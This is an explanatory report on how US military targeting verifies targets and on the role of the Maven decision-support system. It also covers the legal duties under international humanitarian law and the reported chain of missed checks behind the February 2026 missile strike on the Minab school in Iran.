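# Verification Requirements in Military AI Targeting Systems and Wrongful Strikes

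## What does it mean to verify a target, and where does software come in?

Target verification means confirming, before an attack, that an object or person is what the attacker believes it to be and is lawful to strike. Over the past decade, armed forces have given much of the work around this step to software, some of it built on machine learning. The subject drew wide attention after a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. US forces chose targets in that war with the help of an AI-based system called Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the strike killed over 170 people, most of them children, and that it is unclear whether AI contributed to the error.

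The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object "that performs a function for the adversary" and that commanders consider acting against. NATO's broader definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. Under the US definition, a building becomes a target because of how the enemy uses it, and that use can change while the building stays the same.

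The US data company Palantir built Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone video and still covers other work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system takes in drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. The system produces a map, and image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. A large language model (Anthropic's Claude, during the Iran war) answers questions in plain English, and Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank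 them by importance. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that NATO allies and every US combatant command use Maven. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users is an estimate based on a report of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

### From first sighting to strike

Suppose an enemy army keeps missile parts in a two-storey warehouse beside a country road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the stages such a target goes through, though in practice the stages overlap.

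Collection comes first. A satellite photographs the warehouse, a drone films trucks at the loading door, and a listening post picks up a call about a delivery. Analysts once had to look through all this material themselves, and often nobody did. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. So image-recognition software now labels the trucks and the building first, and an analyst accepts or rejects the labels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as location and shape, from its functional ones. Sensors generally pick up the physical ones directly, but the functional ones are "often difficult to discern," and analysts have to reason them out from known facts. Because the missile parts are indoors, analysts have to infer that the building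 in the photograph is a missile warehouse.

An analyst then writes the inference into a target record, the database entry for a possible target, which gives an identifying number, a location, a function, sources and dates. In 2018 the authoritative US store for such records was the Modernized Integrated Database, which replicates continuously across hundreds of nodes. It also holds the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. When a planner opens the warehouse's electronic folder, software assembles it from the current contents of the databases, so corrections and mistakes both reach everybody quickly.

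Months may pass before anyone wants to strike the warehouse. When a campaign plan calls for cutting the enemy's missile supply, targeteers (the staff who prepare targets) search the database, by hand or automatically, for sites that fit. They nominate the warehouse for development and fill the gaps in its folder. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse moves to a list of candidate targets.

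Review has two parts, target vetting and target validation. In vetting, intelligence analysts check that the information behind the proposal is accurate. The commander decides whether to request this check. Validation is a check, usually by a board, that striking the warehouse serves the commander's aims and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Software passes the folder between reviewers and can show no-strike sites on the same map, but neither function checks whether the building is still a warehouse.

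The air, land and sea headquarters submit the targets they want struck in the coming period, and staff merge them into one ranked draft list. The joint commander approves, amends or rejects the list. If the draft has more targets than the force can hit, staff draw a line across it and expect to hit only the targets above it.

Next, weapon planners work out which munition to use on the warehouse, and how many, with programs that calculate from the building's size and hardness, the fuze and the angle of fall. Analysts fix the aimpoint in three dimensions. Other trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or units best placed to carry out the attack. These calculations can be excellent, but they all assume that the building has been correctly identified.

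The strike may come days after the decision. An air headquarters usually has at least five daily tasking orders in hand at once, from one under assessment to one that looks 72 hours or more ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. They also say staff should check during execution that planned targets are still accurately located and still serve the plan. Another check is positive identification, which means recognising the target from its observed characteristics. For a warehouse, this may mean only that the roof matches the one in the folder.

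After a strike, analysts judge whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did and whether to strike again. Machine-readable reports update the databases automatically, and Klare describes Maven as able to process damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. The first damage assessment establishes that the bomb hit the building listed in the target folder, so it could still record a successful strike if the army had moved out years earlier and a furniture maker had moved in.

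Software's biggest effect here has been to save time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". That may be true, but the exercise result measures efficiency and includes no figure for how many of the targets were wrong. Staff could use the hours they save to check old records or to work on more targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and, by a White House count that Klare cites, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

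### Targets that appear during operations

The warehouse is a prepared target. Staff knew of it, built a folder and scheduled an attack, which US doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become worth hitting, during current operations, usually within the 24-hour period already under way. The two differ in timing, not in the type of object. A building that has been in the database for years can become a target of opportunity overnight because priorities changed, and a mobile launcher can have a complete attack plan ready before anyone finds it.

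For these cases, the stages are condensed into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. In the "fix" step, sensors confirm the target's identity and exact position. The "target" step begins with validation and ends with the decision to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards as for prepared targets but accept that staff may have less detail before the attack.

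*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, gives a fictional example. Software flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which a program intercepts and translates, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol. Another program matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the target. Airwars wrote the story as a warning and the three-minute limit is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that verification can fail in different ways for the two kinds of target. The warehouse file may be thorough but years out of date, while the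 file on the man with the phone is minutes old and contains almost nothing the analyst has had time to check.

In both stories a person decides. Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends targets for people who then choose. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own after someone activates it. One example would be a drone that circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives on any source whose signal matches its library. The difference between the two kinds of system can be small. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after talks with Palantir representatives in May 2026 that the company can automate parts of its platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval through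 a phone or tablet. This is still decision support, because a person approves the target, but much then depends on what that person could see and check before approving it.

Errors also enter in different places. The radar-hunting drone compares its library with what its sensor picks up at that moment, so a six-year-old database entry about a particular site need not cause an error, though a false match can. Software that handles target lists may never use current sensor data from the site, so an old entry can cause an error there.

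### The other meaning of "verification"

In software engineering, verification means testing whether a program meets its specification, and validation means testing whether it serves its purpose in real use. Neither is the same as target verification, and software validation is unrelated to the work of the board that validates targets. A contractor can therefore truthfully report that a targeting program is "fully verified" even if nobody has verified any targets.

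Suppose a program turns target records into a proposed strike list. Its specification requires it to copy the coordinates without error, drop duplicates, remove every site on the no-strike list, and rank the rest by their importance to the enemy's missile supply. In testing, it processes 10,000 records correctly. A command then uses it in a war. One record lists an army warehouse, but the army left three years earlier and a clinic moved in. Nobody updated the record or added the clinic to the no-strike list, so the program finds no match, ranks the warehouse fourth and passes it on. The program worked as specified, but the specification did not require anyone to look at the building.

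Software validation ought to catch a clinic that the database still lists as a warehouse, since the program is meant to list things the force may lawfully attack. But testers will miss the error if they check the program's output against the same database. They would need a recent photograph that shows the change, or someone who has been there.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a milder form of the problem with weather data. An automated link can deliver a forecast to a user who does not understand its weaknesses or know whether a forecaster has reviewed it, which can lead commanders to take risks based on inaccurate or expired information. The Joint Chiefs advise consulting subject experts before relying on such data. Outdated information about a building is harder to recognize than an outdated forecast, because forecasts expire on a schedule everybody understands, while a building's function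 can stay the same for forty years or change in a week.

### How an attack reaches the wrong target

A wrongful engagement is an attack on an object or person that was not a lawful target, because someone misidentified it, had its position wrong or missed a change. The term is no verdict on criminal guilt. It also leaves out the harm to bystanders that planners expect and weigh when they attack a lawful target. Its causes fall into four groups, each with an invented example here:

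- Wrong identity: an analyst takes the long tubes on a truck for rockets. They are irrigation pipes, and the driver is a farmer.
- Wrong place: someone swaps two digits in a coordinate, and the bomb lands with great precision on a bakery 900 metres from the barracks.
- Changed function: an army gives up a signals building and the town turns it into a library. The coordinates are right and the roof looks the same.
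- Changed surroundings: an ammunition depot still holds ammunition, but since the last photograph several hundred displaced families have put up tents along its fence.

The attack on the depot is a borderline case because the depot is still a military object. It counts as a wrongful engagement if it would have been unlawful for planners who knew about the tents to go ahead. It doesn't count as one if the planners knew a few people lived nearby, weighed the risk and attacked within the law.

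The records of the irrigation pipes and the bakery were wrong when they were entered, and a careful colleague with the same evidence might have caught the errors. The records of the library and the depot were correct when analysts wrote them, so rereading the files would not show that they had become outdated, and someone has to check the sites again.

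## What must be verified before an attack, in law and in military doctrine?

The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object and is not specially protected, as hospitals are. The duty is the same whether the target first came from an analyst, a program or a weapon's own sensor.

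Article 52(2) determines what attackers have to verify. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, those last words require a judgement about the object at the time of the attack. A signals building that has become a library fails the test, even if there is strong evidence that it was once used for signals.

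Under Article 52(3), planners who are unsure whether the enemy is using a school, a house or another normally civilian object for military action must presume that it isn't. This helps less when records are old, because the presumption applies only if someone has a doubt. A planner whose database lists a school as a naval building has no reason to suspect that it is a school.

The duties continue after an attack is approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), whoever is able to stop an attack must cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. *Precautions in attack*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes this rule. A pilot who sees children in a playground has to break off the attack. A cruise missile has no pilot, so when several are fired at one target, compliance depends largely on whether anyone checks the first impact before sending the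 next missile. More than one missile hit the school in Minab, and Just Security raises the question of whether officers knew the result of the first strike or had programmed the whole sequence in advance.

### Which of these rules the United States accepts

The United States never ratified the protocol, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Just Security counts both the definition in Article 52(2) and the verification duty in Article 57 as custom. The Pentagon accepts at least the core of this. Its latest report on civilian casualties (US Department of War, 2026) lists feasible precautions among the requirements of the law of war. That phrase is weaker than the treaty's "everything feasible", so there is some room to argue about how far the American duty goes.

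The presumption of civilian use has been more contested. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption, in a passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of commentaries from West Point. It worried that fighters would exploit the presumption by hiding among civilians. According to the legal site Lawfare, Army lawyers taught the same position, that commanders should apply one test to every target and act in good faith on the information they have.

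The Pentagon reversed its position in 2023 and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise, as quoted by the Lieber Institute. Commanders must start from this presumption when making their good-faith judgement. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. When the Pentagon announced the revision, it stressed that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity wars.

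The American approach requires the belief to be reasonable as well as held in good faith. An officer who finds "naval base" in the official database may sincerely believe it, but whether he was entitled to rely on it depends on how old the entry was and what else he could have checked. Under the 2023 wording, an outdated entry is still "information available at the time", and it does indicate a military objective, so it could be enough to displace the presumption. Most of the protection against old records therefore has to come from the duty to verify, which covers only what is "feasible".

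### Does a fast war make less verification feasible?

A treaty on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a commander orders 1,000 strikes in a day, as happened at the start of the Iran war, his staff have a few minutes for each file. It is unclear whether he can then rely on a time limit he created to argue that more checking was not feasible.

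The commander's case starts with the definition of feasibility, which expressly includes military considerations, and speed can be one of the most important. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. If they had spread the same attacks over three weeks to recheck each file, Iran could have moved and fired its launchers, and people would have died from the delay as well. Just Security likewise accepts that feasibility depends on the time and resources available. A rule against large opening attacks would also require states to give up a major advantage, and many would probably ignore it.

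A high tempo arguably does not lower the standard of verification, because the duty falls on people who plan attacks, and the number of strikes in a day is part of the plan. Article 57(1) requires constant care throughout military operations, which would include deciding how many strikes to launch. If a high tempo lowered the standard, a commander could reduce his legal duties by ordering more strikes, and civilians would have the least protection on the most dangerous days. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that once software makes high tempo normal, lawyers may gradually start to measure "feasible" and "reasonable" against that tempo. They cite a reported Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, a rate that would give a commander approving them one at a time 3.6 seconds for each.

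The second argument is much stronger for prepared targets. A building doesn't move, and staff can check it weeks before the war, particularly when their own side chooses the date. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a file with a recent image and a public map. A thousand files would take 500 hours, or ten hours' work for 50 analysts. These figures are invented, but even if checking took five times as long, the effort would be modest compared with that of the campaign. If analysts still ran out of time, the commander could strike the 900 targets they had checked and leave the other 100 for later. That delay would matter little for most old buildings, but the commander's argument about speed has real force when the target is a launcher with a missile ready to fire.

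What counts as feasible also depends on whose conduct is being judged. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault compressed the time for finalising targets. If a targeting officer has four minutes per file, he may truthfully say that he did everything feasible in that time, but the people who set the limit can't use the same defence.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

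In a September 2026 report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/63/61), the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts, found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the Minab school was a military target. It also found that the failure "went beyond negligence".

To establish who fired and at what, the mission relied on the missile type, since the United States was the only party to the conflict with Tomahawks, and on press reports of a preliminary US inquiry, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. Survivors described two hits on the school. The experts concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or incidental damage from the attack on the naval complex next door. They also found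 that the school was clearly identifiable and showed no sign of military use.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it. They had also failed to update their targeting intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. The intelligence about the commander adds a second problem to the usual account of an old database entry. It needs a different check from the building's function, because a person's presence can change in an hour, while a building's function may stay the same for decades.

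The mission concluded from this that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. It classified the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day.

The evidence about the building and the missile looks solid. The finding about what US planners knew is harder to assess, because the mission had to infer it; the Pentagon has published neither its inquiry nor the target folder. In a statement to the Council, recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said the report as a whole drew on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, video, expert information and 75 documents from Iran's government, but that the mission had no access to the country. She described the findings as only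 a partial picture. The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below what a criminal court would need for a conviction.

The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to an AP report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon declined to comment. A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians", which is a denial of deliberate attack, whereas the mission alleged recklessness. US Central Command had already denied in March that it launched any strikes into Lamerd that day.

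### Why negligent verification is hard to prosecute

CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases. Anyone who tried to bring one would have to address the objections in Just Security's analysis, which was published before the mission reported. The analysis treats the failure to verify as a breach of Article 57, separate from the breach involved in hitting a school. But a state can break the law of war without any individual having committed a war crime.

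The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilian objects, and its general rule on mental state requires intent and knowledge. If everyone in the chain thought the school was a naval building, nobody intended to attack a school. In Just Security's reading, gross negligence isn't enough either. Under the statute, military commanders are also liable for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about, but only if the subordinates committed a crime. The United States hasn't joined the Rome Statute. Its own war crimes law covers murder, mutilation and intentionally causing great bodily harm, but exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks.

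The disagreement with the UN mission is mainly about recklessness. A reckless officer realises that a ten-year-old file might be wrong and that people may be living there now, but approves the strike anyway, whereas a negligent officer never considers the possibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) treats serious reckless violations as war crimes, and Lawfare also accepts that sufficiently reckless individuals may be guilty of a war crime. Lawyers had already disagreed about this after a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) explains that some lawyers trained in continental European systems read "intentionally" widely enough to include knowingly taking a risk, while most from common-law countries don't. The mission also named a different offence, launching an indiscriminate attack, which the Rome Statute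 doesn't list separately for wars between states.

Even on the wider reading, a prosecutor must show that a particular person was aware of the risk. The Los Angeles Times describes an analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. So someone in the US government had the information, but that doesn't show that anyone who approved the strike had it. The mission could find that "the US" was aware of a risk by treating the government as one actor, but a criminal court can't convict one person by combining what several people knew.

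Woodcock and Dorsey suggest a way around this. A former target analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says that colleagues repeatedly warned their superiors about outdated records and that the leadership considered the maintenance acceptable. If that is true, senior officials knew the database was unreliable even if they had never heard of the school. Whether a general awareness of bad records amounts to recklessness about one building is unsettled, but this argument is stronger than one that requires someone to have known about the playground.

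According to Just Security, a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They do not have to prove an intention to attack civilians. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or a software contractor could not be charged with it. Because the offence requires a specific duty, a prosecution would depend on which checks US rules make compulsory.

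### What US doctrine makes mandatory

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their targeting manual as authoritative, meaning that commanders follow it unless exceptional circumstances call for something else. Some of its checks are firmer than others.

Vetting is at the commander's discretion, but a target must be validated before it goes on the joint target list. Just Security also describes military lawyers at each level of command who confirm that proposed targets are lawful. But the validation board and the lawyers normally work from the target folder. If the folder describes a naval building, a competent lawyer will correctly advise that naval buildings are lawful targets.

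Just Security reads the manual as requiring current data and a review of all available intelligence, so officers can't simply accept a label inherited from a database. The Joint Chiefs say only that later checks for new information *should* happen, by intelligence agencies before the decision and by staff during execution. The former DIA analyst says internal rules went further and required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. If he's right, the United States had a definite age limit and let records exceed it. Even a record within the limit could be five years old, and a building could have become a school in that time.

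No-strike lists, by contrast, start from the protected site. In a 2009 instruction on no-strike lists and estimating civilian harm, the Joint Chiefs put schools in the more protected of two categories, alongside hospitals, embassies and places of worship. They also defined positive identification as reasonable certainty about an object's function as well as its position, which requires more than matching a roof to a photograph. A school's legal protection doesn't depend on the list, but in practice the list is what the planner sees. If nobody has added the school to the list, the check returns nothing, and a planner in a hurry may take that as permission.

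Another possible safeguard was a review by a civilian harm mitigation team, the staff who map civilian life around targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that these reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and that no such team reviewed the Minab site.

The press reports and the legal commentators are therefore describing different things. A commander may skip vetting, but he may not attack without a reasonable and current basis for believing that the target is military. The public texts let him decide how current that basis must be, and they do not require a dated observation of the site before approval. An officer charged with dereliction would have a harder time defending a decision to pass on a ten-year-old label without any check than a decision to skip vetting, which doctrine left to his discretion.

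### Do the rules reach the software?

These duties all fall on people, including those who plan or decide on attacks, commanders, analysts and lawyers. None of the duties requires software to display the date of the last observation or to reject a record that is too old. Each person might therefore assume that the software is checking. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir told the newspaper that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies."

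Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the treaty rule that comes closest to regulating the technology itself. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but the Pentagon has had its own policy of reviewing new weapons since 1974.

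The drone that hunts for radar signals clearly needs such a review. It selects and attacks targets itself, so reviewers have to ask how reliably it can tell a military radar from a civilian one. Article 36 doesn't mention software and doesn't settle whether decision-support software needs a review too. One argument against a review is that the software injures nobody and is closer to a map or a radio, which are not reviewed as weapons. The argument for one is that "method of warfare" is a broad term, and a system that finds, ranks and assigns targets affects who is attacked more than many weapons do. This argument gets stronger the less the human does, for example when an operator taps to approve a target and the software passes it straight to a weapon. States publish few of their reviews, so their practice offers little help.

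A review might also miss the problem, because it takes place before a force adopts the system and considers how the force expects to use it. A targeting program with accurate records could pass, go into service, and then draw on a database that nobody has maintained for ten years. To catch this, the reviewers would have to treat the records and the checks on them as part of the method of warfare under review, and repeat the review when either changed.

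## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

The US government has published no account of how it came to attack the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The evidence about the building is good, because commercial satellites photographed it for years and the school posted pictures of its pupils online. But almost everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg and CNN did much of that reporting and other outlets repeated it, so a claim that appears in many outlets may come from only a few people.

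### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, the Turkish news site Harici's summary of a CNN investigation. The Los Angeles Times, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, says the work on walls and entrances ended in 2017. The dates may differ because CNN and Bloomberg had different images.

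An image from 2018 shows the school's brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. Another, from December 2025, shows dozens of children playing in the yard. *USIR260228a* (2026), Airwars' file on the attack, cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had had an online presence for years, including dozens of photographs of the children.

According to unnamed officials, an analyst's 2019 note never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Bloomberg's earlier reporting, says other staff reviewed the building several times and nobody corrected the database.

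Accounts differ on the age of the evidence in the file. CNN's sources said the information was more than ten years old. According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. Both could be true if someone attached a newer picture to an older description. But a picture from about 2019 should already have shown the pitch and the painted walls. If the seven-year figure is right, outdated imagery can't be the whole explanation, because the file held a picture of a school and either nobody looked at it or whoever did failed to recognise the school.

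### How the old label reached the strike list

Before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of target records but ran out of time. CNN's sources, as cited by Harici, said the analysts prioritized moving targets that US forces expected to hit early and places that immediately threatened American troops. Fixed buildings ranked lower, so the record for the Guard facility beside the school was not updated. That order made some sense, since a launcher can move in an hour. But commanders still received the records that analysts had not updated.

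Senior officers approved the targets despite warnings about the intelligence behind them. Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that three people told CNN the officers received messages saying the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts appeared in the software that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A target needed a senior officer's approval to go onto a strike list. Two of the sources said the officers approved the targets despite the alerts for "expediency", according to KEYT, a local broadcaster that carried CNN's text. It is unclear whether the officers dismissed the warnings one at a time or for a whole list at once.

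The site then went into Maven with its old label and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officers at Central Command (Centcom) used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026).

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the school had its own target record. Bloomberg's officials say the school site was still wrongly labeled as a Guard facility, while CNN's sources describe an old record for the facility next door. If one record covered the whole compound, an analyst could have checked it in February, correctly confirmed that the naval base was still there, and left the school on the list. The analyst would have had to check each building to find the error.

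### The strike and the conflicting counts

The war began on a Saturday morning, while pupils were in class. When teachers heard the news, the school closed and phoned parents. According to testimony that Airwars collected, one mother took her call at 11:08, and her husband reached the school at 11:20, just as a missile hit. A teacher standing in the yard put the first hit at about 11:16. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor gave a time of around 10:45 for the strike, but that is hard to reconcile with the phone calls.

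Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds, and the teacher in the yard also counted two. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three, and a 12-year-old who was at home that morning heard three explosions. The extra explosion may have come from the base. Satellite images show precision strikes on at least six Guard buildings there (Defense One, 2026), and people at a distance could not have known where each missile landed. Airwars gives the count as "at least two".

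Witnesses also disagree about how much time passed between the hits, which determines whether anyone could have called off the second missile. The teacher said less than a minute, and an 11-year-old survivor said a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer interval, in which staff moved children to the prayer room and the principal phoned parents before the second missile struck there. But the doctor was probably repeating what others had said, and the mother of a teacher who died in the prayer room seems to place the move before the first hit. If the shorter estimates are right, nobody at Centcom had time to assess the first impact, and any useful check had to come before launch.

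The death toll changed as investigators identified bodies. Iranian reports on the first day initially put it at 40, and it later reached 168. In March, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure that Human Rights Watch repeated. Some outlets misread the numbers. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report, attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to state media, whereas others gave 168 as the total.

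On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the total from 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Since he treated 168 as the earlier total, the version with 168 children is almost certainly a mistake. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40 percent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, so double counting in the early days is likely. (Press reports usually call it a girls' school, but boys used the ground floor and girls the one above, and the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.)

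Airwars uses a stricter rule, adding a name from an official list to its minimum only if it can find a source independent of the government. Its count rose from 152 in an earlier version to 157 named dead by October, 123 of them children. That is the best available figure, though outsiders have had little chance to check it on the ground. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reports that the agency could not reach the site and that foreign media need explicit permission to report there.

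The dispute over responsibility is only political. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, KTNV reported in March. In July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had carried out the strike, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. The investigative group Bellingcat had also located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the Guard compound, with smoke already rising near the school.

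### The missed chances

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said no single decision caused the strike. They spoke of a series of smaller decisions and of several points at which someone could have caught the error. Besides the 2019 note and the warnings, the published accounts point to these:

- Nobody acted on a recent image. The new entrance, the pitch and the paint were visible to anyone who compared a current picture with an old one.
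- Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took several minutes with Maven.
- Reviewers normally look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they see something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked.
- Commanders could have requested target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether Centcom requested it.
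- No civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site.

The Pentagon formalised its civilian harm programme in 2022, in an action plan and an instruction that ProPublica traces to work begun under the first Trump presidency. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* puts the programme at 200 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of it, cutting several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 staff. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and the command refilled only a few posts during operations in Iran.

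The cuts were one reason nobody from the team saw the file. Officials told Bloomberg that another was a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Even a team of ten would not have helped if planners still didn't send it the targets.

### What Centcom staff expected of Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff thought Maven would flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Perhaps the older databases showed such warnings, and staff assumed that software drawing on more than 150 data sources would do at least as much, but this is a guess and the inquiry may find a better explanation.

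Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding errors in the intelligence, and told Bloomberg there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's inputs. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

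Palantir may well have delivered what the contract required while officers relied on a function the software didn't have. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing published contradicts it. The misunderstanding should have been easy to clear up. Some of the former senior officers Palantir employs work inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, and a user could have asked one of them whether Maven checked the age of a record.

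After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would rule the target out and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers or examples. The addition suggests that the February version lacked these functions and that Palantir could build them within months, though it doesn't prove that the February version was defective.

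### Did people fail, or did AI?

Albergotti's Semafor article, published 18 days after the strike, blames people rather than AI. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, point to the thousands who gather intelligence and build target lists years ahead of a war. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was an old, fixed target. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple web search would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

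He is right that the error began with a label that was wrong years before it entered Maven, and nothing reported so far suggests that an image-recognition model mistook a school for a naval building. But his article came out before officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. His best argument, that software could easily have found the school, also weakens his case. If that is true, the military's main targeting software could have been looking for the school, and it matters why the Pentagon had not asked for that.

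Speed mattered, since CNN's sources say the commanders set the warnings aside to save time. Some also blame AI for making the campaign so fast that nobody had a chance to check, but it's less clear that the school would have been spared if staff had still had the hours Maven saved. They used to spend those hours on jobs such as working out how each target served the aims of an operation, which doesn't require anyone to look at a photograph. The record had also been wrong for about ten years, including long periods when there was no rush.

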